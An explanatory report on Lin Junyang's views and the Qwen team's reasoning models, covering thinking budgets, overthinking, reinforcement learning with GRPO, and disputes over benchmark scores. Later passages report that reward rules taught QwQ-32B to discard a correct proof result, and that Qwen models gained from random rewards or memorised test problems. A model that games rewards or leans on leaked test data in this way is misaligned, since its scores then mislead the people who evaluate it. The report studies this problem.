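# Lin Junyang on reasoning models: QwQ, QVQ and the scaling of reinforcement learning

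## Who is Lin Junyang, and what is a reasoning model?

Lin Junyang, who also goes by Justin Lin, is an AI researcher. Until March 2026 he was technical lead of Qwen, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Under him the Qwen team released several reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer.

These models bear on the practical question of how much capability comes from letting a model think longer and how much from training it with more reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for good attempts. Longer thinking uses extra compute every time a user asks something, while more RL uses a great deal of compute once, before release. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* draws a similar distinction between reasoning that a model achieves while answering and reasoning that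 it gains from dedicated training. In practice the two tend to occur together, since RL is a large part of what enables a model to use long thinking well, so it is hard to attribute a gain to one or the other.

Lin's answer carries weight because he has run the experiments. His team trained reasoning models and let anyone download them, so outsiders could check the results. His personal page, *Junyang Lin*, includes *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, a 2025 paper on an RL method for large models, among his selected papers. He has also shifted his emphasis in public. In mid-2025 he was showing an audience of developers how scores rose with longer thinking, but by March 2026 he was writing that longer reasoning does not automatically make a model more intelligent. For most of that time, however, he was describing his own employer's products, which is a reason to give his answer less weight.

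According to Dina (2026), in *The man who built Qwen has a new lab*, Lin has a bachelor's degree in English literature and a master's in linguistics from Peking University, and in 2019 he joined DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research institute. There he worked on text generation for Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. AI Engineer's *Junyang Lin* mentions KOBE, a system from those years that wrote personalised product descriptions. He then moved to Qwen and became its technical lead. On 4 March 2026 he announced his departure on X: "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen" (quoted in Caixin's *In Profile*, 2026). In August 2026 he announced Pragmatik Labs, a Shanghai company that develops agents, which are AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. According to Cheng Yu (2026), in *Ex-Alibaba Qwen engineer launches new AI startup in Shanghai*, the company aims to build agents that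 can operate in both the digital and the physical world. Its name comes from pragmatics, the study of meaning in context. A friend had recommended the subject to Lin, and it led him to linguistics.

### From pretraining to reasoning

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word may be a single token, while a rare one may be several. The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. According to Qwen's release post, Qwen3, released in April 2025, was pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens, up from 18 trillion for its predecessor, Qwen2.5. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights or parameters, and the "32B" in QwQ-32B means that it has 32 billion of them. When a developer publishes these numbers, the model is open-weight, and anyone with a large enough computer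 can run it, study it or train it further. In *QwQ*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) describes how he ran QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024, fetching it as a 20-gigabyte download and then asking it questions.

After pretraining, a model can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Further training can turn it into an instruct model, which follows instructions and answers directly. In *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, Lin writes that the builders of a good instruct model reward short, direct, correctly formatted and quick replies for bulk office jobs such as rewriting, labelling and extracting data. The builders of a reasoning model reward spending more tokens on a hard problem and exploring alternative paths, as long as the extra work makes the final answer correct more often.

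A reasoning trace is the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Qwen's release post for QwQ-32B-Preview includes a long one. The task is to put one pair of parentheses into 1 + 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 + 8 × 9 so that the result is 479. The model first calculates that the expression equals 141 without parentheses. It then tries more than a dozen placements, with results such as 143, 169, 387 and 837, and three times works out the one that gives 275. The trace also considers whether the puzzle hides a trick. Finally the model tries 1 + 2 × (3 + 4 × 5 + 6) × 7 + 8 × 9, repeats the arithmetic and answers. The trace is clumsy and repetitive, but the answer is correct. A model that had to answer at once would have needed to find that placement without writing out any of the search.

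Every token of a trace adds to test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering rather than during training. More of it means longer waits and higher costs for users. When Willison asked QwQ-32B-Preview to draw a pelican on a bicycle, the model wrote for 227 seconds before producing the picture. Developers can limit this by setting a thinking budget, the maximum number of tokens a model may use for its reasoning trace. In *The Future of Qwen*, Lin (2025) gives the example of a problem that takes 8,000 tokens to think through. With a budget of 32,000, the model finishes thinking and answers without using the rest, but with a budget of 4,000 the trace is cut off halfway.

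Models learn to write useful traces largely through RL with verifiable rewards. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, and writes a complete attempt, which researchers call a rollout. For a maths problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for a programming task it runs the code against tests. Attempts that pass earn a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make similar working more likely. Over many rollouts the model gets better at reaching right answers without anyone writing out the steps for it. The parentheses puzzle would suit this method well, because a program only has to evaluate the line and check whether it comes to 479. A condolence letter has no answer that a program can check in this way, and for such open-ended tasks developers have often relied on ratings of which answer people prefer. Lin considers these ratings a much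 weaker signal, because they push the model towards sounding plausible rather than being correct. According to The Decoder, QwQ-32B was trained using an accuracy checker for maths and a server that executed the model's code. However, checking only the final answer does not detect faulty working that happens to end in the right number.

### o1, DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen releases

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, brought reasoning models to the public with o1 in September 2024. People already knew that a language model often does better at maths if the user asks it to work step by step. OpenAI used RL to train o1 to think before it answers. For Lin, o1 showed that thinking could be a distinct capability that a developer trains for and offers to users. At a summit in January 2026, Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, used made-up figures to illustrate the jump in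 performance that a new paradigm can bring. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he describes a model that goes from 10 points on maths problems to 80, thanks to RL and strong chains of thought.

OpenAI did not release o1's weights, and outsiders could not tell how hard it would be to build a similar model. The Chinese company DeepSeek largely answered that question in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model that it presented as competitive with o1. According to Lin, R1 proved that this kind of training could be reproduced and scaled up outside the laboratories that started it, and also showed how much dedicated work on algorithms and computing infrastructure it requires.

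Qwen's first attempt came between the two, some weeks before R1, and Willison called it "clearly inspired" by o1. The releases that matter for Lin's views are these:

- 27 November 2024: QwQ-32B-Preview, an experimental reasoning model for text, with open weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.
- 24 December 2024: QVQ-72B-Preview, an experimental model that reasons about images, for which the team switched from Apache 2.0 to a licence of its own, as Willison (2024), in *Trying out QvQ*, noted.
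- 5 March 2025: QwQ-32B, the successor to the first preview. In the passage that Willison (2025), in *QwQ-32B*, quotes, the team rates it as comparable to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them at a time.
- 29 April 2025: Qwen3, a family of eight open-weight models with hybrid thinking, which means that one model can either reason at length or answer at once.

The evidence about these models consists mostly of scores on six tests:

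- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for strong secondary-school pupils in which every answer is a whole number.
- MATH-500 consists of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of competition mathematics.
- GPQA asks graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine.
- LiveCodeBench sets programming problems and runs the model's code to see whether it works.
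- MMMU tests understanding of images and text together, with university-level questions from many subjects.
- MathVision sets competition maths problems that come with a figure.

A program can mark, or very nearly mark, the answers to all six tests, which is also what a verifiable reward requires. The tests therefore resemble the problems used to train a model with RL on checkable answers, and a high score is little evidence of how the model would handle a vague request from a customer. AIME's small size also limits what a score can prove. The two papers from one year contain 30 questions in total, so a single question moves the score by more than three percentage points.

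Scores from 2024 and 2025 can still show what a method added at the time, but they are no guide to what models can do today. In 2026 Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues found that frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in particular, can interpret and even modify another machine-learning model's raw weights when given them as plain text. A day later Willison reported in *64 posts tagged “qwen”* that Qwen 3.8 27B, which has fewer parameters than QwQ-32B, could also interpret such weights while running on his laptop.

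### Team statements and Lin's own

The posts on Qwen's blog from these years are signed "Qwen Team", and the model cards (the descriptions that accompany a download) also credit the team. Qwen's *QvQ 72B Preview* (2024), for example, lists "Qwen Team" as the author of the release post. Lin was the technical lead and may well have shaped these texts, but they show what the team chose to publish, which is not necessarily his own opinion. The post for QwQ-32B-Preview, for instance, compares the model's grasp of mathematics to a flower opening to the sun, and it is not known who wrote that sentence.

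There are three main sources for Lin's own views. The earliest is *The Future of Qwen*, his June 2025 talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, a conference for developers. He was there to present Alibaba's models and spoke mostly about what had gone well. The second is the AGI-Next summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, where he gave a speech and sat on a panel, still as Qwen's technical lead. He was franker there about limits, including his team's shortage of computing power. The English text is ChinaTalk's translation from Chinese, which cut the discussion to about half its length, so fine points of wording may be the translator's.

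The third source is the essay Lin published on his own site in March 2026, the month he left Alibaba. It is the fullest and most self-critical statement of his views. He writes that the team "did not get everything right" when it tried to combine reasoning and direct answers in one model. He also argues for what he calls agentic thinking, in which a model reasons in order to act and revises its plans based on feedback from its surroundings. In August 2026 he announced a company that builds agents, which gave him a commercial stake in the subject, though his interest in it predates the company.

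Lin and the Qwen team sometimes express the same view. Qwen's post on Qwen3 ends by saying the team believes the field is moving from an era of training models to one of training agents. Lin repeats this almost word for word in his essay, referring back to the post and using "we", so this report attributes the view to both. It attributes claims that only the team has made, including most of the benchmark scores, to the team.

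## Does thinking for longer make a model better?

Longer thinking helps a great deal on hard problems with checkable answers, such as competition maths. It helps little on easy questions and makes answers worse on some tasks. The evidence, beginning with his team's first reasoning model, therefore supports both Lin's early enthusiasm for long reasoning traces and his later doubts.

### QwQ-32B-Preview

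QwQ-32B-Preview has 32.5 billion parameters. The question, the reasoning trace and the answer together must fit into 32,768 tokens. PromptLayer, which sells tools for managing prompts, says the base model is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an earlier instruct model from the same team. The official model card, Qwen's *QwQ-32B-Preview*, lists the model as its own base, so it can't be used to check this.

In the release post, Qwen reported 65.2% on GPQA, 50.0% on AIME, 90.6% on MATH-500 and 50.0% on LiveCodeBench. The team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 49.5% on a subset of GPQA, 18.8% on AIME 2024 and 84.6% on MATH-500. If PromptLayer is right about the base, going from the instruct model to the reasoning model more than doubled the AIME score and added six points on the easier MATH-500. That change involved new training as well as longer traces, so the figures do not show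 the effect of length alone.

The team acknowledged that the model might mix languages or reason in circles without reaching an answer. They also said that its safety measures needed more work, and that its common sense and feel for nuance lagged behind its maths and code. Users soon ran into some of these problems, mentioning infinite loops and stray Chinese characters in early discussion threads on Hugging Face, the site where developers download such models.

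Some users could not reproduce the scores either. In *Can't reproduce the evaluation result of GPQA dataset*, Rinn000 reported getting far less than 60% on GPQA, and another user got 37%. In *Evaluation Details of QwQ-32B-Preview on LiveCodeBench Benchmark*, survivi could not reach the score of 50.0 on LiveCodeBench, and someone else reported 35 to 38. Both threads include requests for the team's settings, but neither shows a reply from the team. cizhenshi raised the same question about the later QwQ-32B in *How does LiveCodeBench test?* and did get a reply, which pointed to an evaluation tool called EvalScope and a guide to the steps.

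Settings probably explain much of the shortfall. For *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran QwQ-32B-Preview and measured 59.6% on GPQA, 46.7% on AIME 2024 and 93.0% on MATH-500. That leaves a real gap on GPQA, but AIME has only 30 questions, so the difference between 46.7% and 50.0% is one question. In their runs the model wrote an average of 3,228 tokens per GPQA question, but the sample code on the model card stops it after 512. Anyone who copied that limit would have cut off most traces before the answer. survivi also noticed that the model had trouble following instructions on code format, which may lead a marking program to reject correct code.

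A reasoning model can outscore instruct models even when its own score is low. In *Results on AI-MO/aimo-validation-aime*, tugstugi reports that QwQ-32B-Preview answered 25 of 90 AIME problems correctly, compared with 11 for the smaller Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 13 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in maths.

### QVQ-72B-Preview and the fading image

Four weeks later the team tried long reasoning on images. It built QVQ-72B-Preview on Qwen2-VL-72B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Qwen published these scores, in per cent:

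| Test | Qwen2-VL-72B (base) | QVQ-72B-Preview | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 64.5 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 70.4 | 77.3 |
| MathVista | 70.5 | 71.4 | 63.8 | 65.3 | 71.0 |
| MathVision | 25.9 | 35.9 | 30.4 | 35.6 | no score |
| OlympiadBench | 11.2 | 20.4 | 25.9 | no score | no score |

MathVista tests mathematical reasoning about puzzles, graphs and figures from academic papers, and OlympiadBench consists of olympiad-level problems in maths and physics. The scores do not support the claim in Qwen's release post that QVQ was "effectively closing the gap" with o1 on the three maths and science tests. Of those three, only MathVista has an o1 score, and the base model was already within half a point of it before it was trained to reason at length. On MMMU, QVQ closed less than half of the gap between its base model and o1. On OlympiadBench, it scored 5.5 points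 below GPT-4o, which does not write a long reasoning trace before answering. QVQ's improvement over its base model is more convincing, at ten points on MathVision and nine on OlympiadBench.

The team did not recommend QVQ as a full replacement for its base model. It found no significant improvement in recognising people, animals or plants. It also warned that the model may gradually lose focus on the image during multi-step reasoning and start to invent details.

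Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on QVQ-72B-Preview in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*. They dropped the MathVista questions that the model could answer without the image, about 31% of them. On the rest, they let the model reason normally, divided each trace into eight equal parts, and restarted the model from various points with the image removed. The model scored 43.1% with the image available throughout and 40.9% when they removed it halfway through. Removing it early lowered the score by about 20 points.

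This happens because the trace keeps repeating the words of the problem ("triangle ABC", "equation (1)"), so they stay close to the text being generated. The image enters only once, at the start, and each new sentence of working pushes it further back. Sun and colleagues also examined the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier piece of input influences the next token. After roughly the first fifth of the trace, the image received almost no weight.

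The small loss at the halfway point could also be because the model may have already written down everything it needed from the picture. But if it has misread something, it goes on reasoning from its own mistaken description. Sun and colleagues trained models to look at a compressed copy of the image again midway, and improved on the previous best average across five tests by 3.4 points. Work on the problem continues with *Remember-R1* (2026), which uses RL to reward a model for keeping visual details in the later steps of its trace.

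### The return on a larger thinking budget

In his June 2025 talk, Lin showed a chart of QVQ's accuracy on MathVision against its maximum thinking length. Accuracy was 43.5% at 4,000 tokens, 45.6% at 8,000, 46.7% at 16,000 and 48.1% at 24,000. Each extra thousand tokens added an average of 0.53 points between 4,000 and 8,000, 0.14 between 8,000 and 16,000, and 0.18 between 16,000 and 24,000. The return dropped sharply after 8,000 tokens and then stayed roughly level. The last two gains differ by 0.3 points, or about nine problems if the team ran all 3,040 in MathVision, which is too few to show that the return rose again.

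These averages divide the gains by the number of tokens the model was allowed to write, but it can write fewer. A problem that the model finishes in 3,000 tokens uses the same number of tokens under every limit, so the gain per token actually written must have been higher than the averages.

Lin's slide is labelled only "QVQ", but it almost certainly describes QVQ-Max, which the team released in 2025, rather than the earlier preview. The preview scored 35.9% on MathVision, well below the lowest point on the curve, and Qwen's release post for QVQ-Max also has a chart of MathVision accuracy against maximum thinking length.

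Lin made the same case for text with Qwen3, whose hybrid thinking lets researchers compare long reasoning and direct answers within one model. In the first two stages of training, the team taught the model to reason at length, using worked examples and then RL on maths and code. In the third, called thinking mode fusion, it trained the model on a mixture of long traces and direct answers. The direct answers included an empty space for the trace, so that both kinds of response had the same format. The fourth stage applied RL to a wider range of tasks. Users choose the mode with a short flag in the prompt.

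The thinking budget builds on this. When a trace reaches the limit, the software stops it and inserts a first-person sentence to the effect that time is short and the model must answer now. In Lin's example, this happens to the 8,000-token problem when the budget is 4,000 tokens. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the team never trained the model to answer from an unfinished trace, and the ability emerged once the model had learned both modes.

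Lin said that Qwen3 scored just over 40 on AIME 2024 with a very small thinking budget and above 80 with 32,000 tokens. He did not name the model in that passage, but the figures fit Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest in the family, which scores 40.1 with thinking off and 85.7 with thinking on. A very small budget therefore gave about the same score as no thinking. Lin advised that if an application needs 95% accuracy and 8,000 tokens achieve that, there is no reason to use more.

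Maths competitions show longer thinking at its best, though. The technical report gives scores for Qwen3-235B-A22B in both modes across many kinds of task, among them these:

| Test | Thinking off | Thinking on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 24.7 | 81.5 | +56.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.1 | 85.7 | +45.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.3 | 70.7 | +35.4 |
| GPQA (Diamond subset) | 62.9 | 71.1 | +8.2 |
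| MATH-500 | 91.2 | 98.0 | +6.8 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 89.2 | 92.7 | +3.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.2 | 83.4 | +0.2 |
| Arena-Hard (human preference) | 96.1 | 95.6 | −0.5 |

With thinking turned on, one of the model's AIME scores more than triples, but its instruction following doesn't improve. Some of the large differences must come from training rather than the length of the reasoning, because the RL on maths and code trained the model's long reasoning and not its direct answers.

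### Why the team separated the modes again

The team soon moved away from its first form of hybrid thinking. Its 2507 models, named after July 2025, came in separate Instruct and Thinking versions, including pairs at 30 and 235 billion parameters. Lin explained the change in his March 2026 essay. He writes that in early 2025 many in the team wanted a single system with adjustable effort, which would ideally adjust automatically between answering at once and thinking hard. He still thinks the idea is right and attributes the difficulty to the data.

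Making one set of weights run in two modes is fairly easy, but assembling training examples that teach both well is much harder, because the two modes reward opposite habits. Lin argues that without careful selection, each kind of example makes the model worse at the other mode. The reasoning traces become bloated and indecisive, and the direct answers become less reliable and more expensive. Many commercial customers also wanted only cheap direct answers in bulk, and gained nothing from a merged model. With two separate lines of models, the team could work on each problem by itself.

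Lin gives no scores for merged and separate models trained on comparable data, so his explanation of what went wrong is an insider's account. It is credible partly because it reflects poorly on his own team's work.

He also gives a fair account of the case for merging the two modes. Anthropic introduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a hybrid model with a thinking budget that developers could set, arguing that reasoning should be an integrated ability rather than a separate product. Two Chinese models, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's V3.1, also combined the modes. The Qwen team had argued in its technical report that one model is cheaper and simpler to run than two. Lin judges a merged model by whether it offers a smooth range of reasoning effort or behaves like two different models joined together.

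Qwen has since gone back to combining thinking and non-thinking modes in one model. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a comparison of models that handle images, ran Qwen3.8-27B and five Qwen3.5 models with thinking on and off, and Qwen3.8-27B also has a setting for reasoning effort. The two modes can still perform differently when neither does any thinking. Qwen3.8-27B and several Gemma models were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate on images and video in thinking mode with an empty trace than with thinking switched off.

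Lin argues in his essay that very long visible reasoning is often a sign that a model allocates its effort badly. If it reasons about everything at the same length, "it may be failing to prioritize, failing to compress, or failing to act". He credits Anthropic with a more disciplined approach, in which the intended work determines the thinking, so a coding model should reason to find its way around a codebase or recover from an error. He expects agentic thinking to replace much of the long reasoning that models do in isolation.

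### Overthinking

His own team's first reasoning model provides some of the best evidence for this view. Chen and colleagues asked QwQ-32B-Preview for the sum of 2 and 3. It reached the answer after 39 tokens, then produced 12 more solutions, trying binary and Roman numerals along the way, and stopped at 901 tokens.

To see how typical this was, they split the responses of QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 to three sets of maths problems into separate solutions. When a response contained the right answer, the first solution already had it in more than 92% of cases. They also calculated the share of its tokens a model had used when it first reached a correct answer, counting unsolved problems as zero. For QwQ-32B-Preview, this averaged 52.3% on MATH-500 and 41.9% on a set of primary-school problems. The model also gave more solutions to easy MATH-500 problems than to hard ones, 3.7 against 3.0.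 This is close to what Lin describes, although the model did use more tokens in total on harder problems.

Chen and colleagues then trained the model to be brief. They sampled ten responses to each training problem, kept the correct ones, cut each one down to the first two solutions that reached the right answer, and taught the model to prefer these to its longest responses. On MATH-500, the average length fell from 2,408 tokens to 1,331, while accuracy went from 93.0% to 92.8%. On GPQA, length fell by about a third and accuracy by half a point. On AIME 2024, the model used little more than half the tokens and accuracy dropped from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of one question. A stricter version that kept only the first correct solution lowered MATH-500 accuracy to 91.0%, so one round of checking does seem to help.

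This result is compatible with Lin's rising curves, on which less room for thinking meant lower scores, because the two experiments shorten the trace in different ways. A small thinking budget cuts the model off partway through its reasoning, whereas Chen and colleagues trained the model to need less reasoning. Lin's curves therefore make length look more important than it is, since the interruption itself causes some of the drop in scores. AIME has too few questions to show whether shortening the trace lowers accuracy more on the hardest problems.

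A trace can also be long because the model abandons ideas too soon. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) examines QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on hard maths problems and finds that they change approach more often in their wrong answers, dropping promising ideas early and using extra tokens without benefit. Shortening every trace would not make the models pursue those ideas further.

Later Qwen models still sometimes fail to stop reasoning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that, in tests, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B reasoned indefinitely without answering on a noticeable share of prompts, so the testers had to impose a limit of 32,000 tokens. Larger models in the same families stopped much more reliably.

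Thinking can make a model less accurate when its total output is tightly limited. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered 1,319 school maths problems under a single token limit covering both the reasoning trace and the answer. At 256 tokens, it got 87.5% right without thinking and 18.0% with thinking, because almost every trace hit the limit before reaching an answer. Thinking matched non-thinking only at 2,048 tokens. Qwen's thinking budget is less harsh because it leaves room for an answer after the trace is cut off, but the result matters to anyone who limits total output to save money.

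Models do badly on some tasks even when they can reason at length. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) finds that longer reasoning does not reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic tests but can reduce it on tasks its researchers designed to expose such failures. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports a similar decline on questions that require factual knowledge. This is plausible because longer reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

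Current models still gain a lot from thinking for longer when a task requires it. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of models must take the right actions on a simulated bomb before time runs out. Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of 216 episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with a cap of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap. The capped teams ran out of time less often than those without thinking but took more wrong actions, 109 against 97. Removing the cap also raised the number of episodes in which a team never acted from 36 to 51. Lin's phrase "failing to act" fairly describes those 51 episodes, even though the success rate was highest without the cap.

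## How was QwQ-32B trained, and what did reinforcement learning add?

Longer traces only help a model that has learned to use them, and the Qwen team used QwQ-32B to explore how far RL could improve that ability. By Lin's account, RL raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from about 65 to 80, so the model could already achieve most of its final score before that RL began. Outside experiments on related Qwen models also suggest that some of RL's apparent gains come from pretraining.

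### The recipe

Qwen's release post, which covers the training in one paragraph, says the team began with a "cold-start checkpoint", a saved version of the model from before RL. The post doesn't define the term, but a cold start usually means a short round of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples until it writes usable traces. Qwen's model card names Qwen2.5-32B as the base and lists both supervised fine-tuning and RL. *Compact Reasoning*, an article by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, states that the team skipped fine-tuning before RL, which seems to conflict with both documents.

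The first RL stage covered only maths and code, with rewards from an answer checker and a code-execution server. The team chose these over a reward model, a separate model trained to score answers. According to the post, performance in both subjects improved throughout training.

The second stage was aimed at general abilities, and here the team did use a reward model, along with some rule-based checks. The team reports that a small number of training steps improved instruction following, agreement with human preferences and performance as an agent, without a significant drop in maths or code.

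The post omits most of what another laboratory would need to repeat the work. It does not name the RL algorithm or the reward model, or give the number of problems, attempts or training steps. It also does not disclose how much computing power was used, although its subject is the scaling of RL.

The team disclosed more about how it trained its next model, Qwen3. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the RL stage for reasoning used only 3,995 problems, each with an automatic check. The team wanted problems that were as hard as possible but still learnable for the cold-start model, and found that many attempts per problem helped. QwQ-32B may have been trained similarly, but Qwen has not confirmed this.

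### One update, worked through

The Qwen3 team used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method that DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. The example below shows how GRPO works in general, but QwQ-32B may have been trained with a different algorithm.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. Correct attempts earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

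advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

The advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, for each correct attempt and −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58, for each wrong one. The eight advantages add up to zero. Training makes the tokens in the two correct attempts more likely and those in the six wrong attempts less likely. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a bad step as much as a good one if the attempt happens to reach the right answer.

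GRPO also uses clipping, which limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability. The limit is typically a 20% change in either direction. If a token in a correct attempt had a probability of 0.30, the update gains from raising it to 0.36 but gains nothing more from raising it further. Clipping matters for the experiments with random rewards below.

If all eight attempts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Problems close to these extremes also waste attempts. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time will get all eight attempts right in about two rounds out of three. This is why the Qwen3 team looked for problems that were hard but learnable. As the model improves, some of its training problems become too easy, and the developers need harder ones to keep it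 learning.

### The comparison with DeepSeek-R1

*Compact Reasoning* gives the scores that Qwen published for QwQ-32B and two competitors, in per cent:

| Test | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 63.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 63.4 | 65.9 | 53.8 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 73.1 | 71.6 | 59.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| BFCL (calling software tools) | 66.4 | 60.3 | 62.8 |

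o1-mini is a smaller version of OpenAI's o1. QwQ-32B is level with R1 on AIME and instruction following, slightly behind on LiveCodeBench and clearly ahead on tool use. These scores support the team's claim of comparable performance on these five tests. They say little about factual knowledge, long documents or open-ended writing.

R1 has about twenty times as many parameters as QwQ-32B, but the difference in computation per token is much smaller, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and QwQ-32B uses all 32.5 billion. QwQ-32B mainly saves memory. Willison lists downloadable versions of 17.2 to 34.8 gigabytes, and Alibaba (2025) advertised the model as suitable for consumer hardware. The computation needed for an answer also depends on the length of the trace, and the sample code on the model card allows up to 32,768 tokens. Without trace lengths for both models,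 the scores do not show which one needed less computation for a correct answer.

Independent results partly confirm the published ones. Design for Online's *Qwen* reproduces scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, including 78% on AIME and 63.1% on LiveCodeBench, both close to Qwen's figures. But the same list gives QwQ-32B only 29% on AIME 2025. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) ran the model four times on each AIME 2025 question and measured 65.8%, plus or minus 8.5 points. The gap suggests different test settings or an error, and the *MathArena* figure is better documented.

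Even that figure is well below 79.5%. The 2025 questions may have been harder, but Balunovic and colleagues also found signs that many models had seen the 2024 questions in training. They compared each model's scores for the two years with those of equally ranked human contestants. Many models did 10 to 20% better on the 2024 exam than this comparison predicted, and QwQ-32B-Preview did about 40% better. QwQ-32B could have seen the 2025 questions in training too, since AIME 2025 took place about a month before the model's release.

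Both models did very badly at writing proofs. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their publication, and experienced competitors graded the solutions. Averaged over four runs, QwQ-32B scored 1.2 points out of 42 and R1 scored 2.0, too small a difference to rank them. The four runs cost $0.42 in total for QwQ-32B and $2.03 for R1. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 soon raised its score to 12.6.

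One of QwQ-32B's failures may be a side effect of its training. Problem 5 was to find all positive integers with a certain property. The model correctly derived that every even number has it, but then rejected this result and gave only 2 as its boxed final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame RL methods that reward a boxed final answer, because these train a model to act as if every problem requires one. That is plausible, though a single solution can't establish the cause.

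### How much came from the base model?

In his June 2025 talk, Lin described a 32-billion-parameter model whose AIME 2024 score rose during RL "from like sixty-five" to 80. On a test of 30 questions, that is four or five more correct answers. He was explaining the work behind QwQ, and the final score is consistent with the published 79.5. He did not say which checkpoint produced the first score, how many training steps separated the two scores, or how many attempts the team averaged for each.

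Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has the same base model, scored 18.8% on this test. If Lin's curve starts at the cold-start checkpoint, most of the gain from 18.8% to 80% came before RL. But the worked examples for a cold start often come from a model that has already had RL, so this split may understate RL's contribution. For example, QwQ-32B generated the candidate solutions for Qwen3's cold start, and the team removed those with wrong answers, heavy repetition or obvious guesswork. RL then raised the largest Qwen3 model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 steps, a gain about as large as the one Lin described.

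Qwen's chart also included distilled models, which DeepSeek made by training existing Qwen and Llama models to imitate R1's output, without applying RL to them. On AIME 2025, Balunovic and colleagues measured 60.0% for the distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and 65.8% for QwQ-32B. The margins of error overlap, so imitating a strong reasoning model may have worked nearly as well as the Qwen team's own RL, at least on this test.

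The most surprising evidence about the base model comes from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Qwen model specialised in maths, with GRPO and changed only the rule for giving rewards. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500. After 300 steps it had gained this many percentage points:

| Which attempts earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
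| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Those matching a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those with any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. They generally failed to help Llama and OLMo models, which come from other developers, so what Qwen's models learned in pretraining probably explains the gain.

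Shao and colleagues point to what they call code reasoning. Before RL, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run it, and these answers were correct far more often than the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" improved its score by 15 points without any training.

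Random rewards can strengthen a habit because of clipping. On average, their upward and downward pushes cancel out, except where a token's probability has moved past one of the clipping limits. There the average push is back towards the old value. With a 20% limit, a token at 0.50 has limits at 0.40 and 0.60. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has an effect, and it pushes the probability up. The model therefore does more of what it already did most of the time. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the reliable gain disappeared and accuracy rose or fell by chance. In their revised version of February 2026, they make the bias from clipping their main explanation.

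In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer a less flattering explanation: the test problems had leaked into Qwen2.5's training data. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly.

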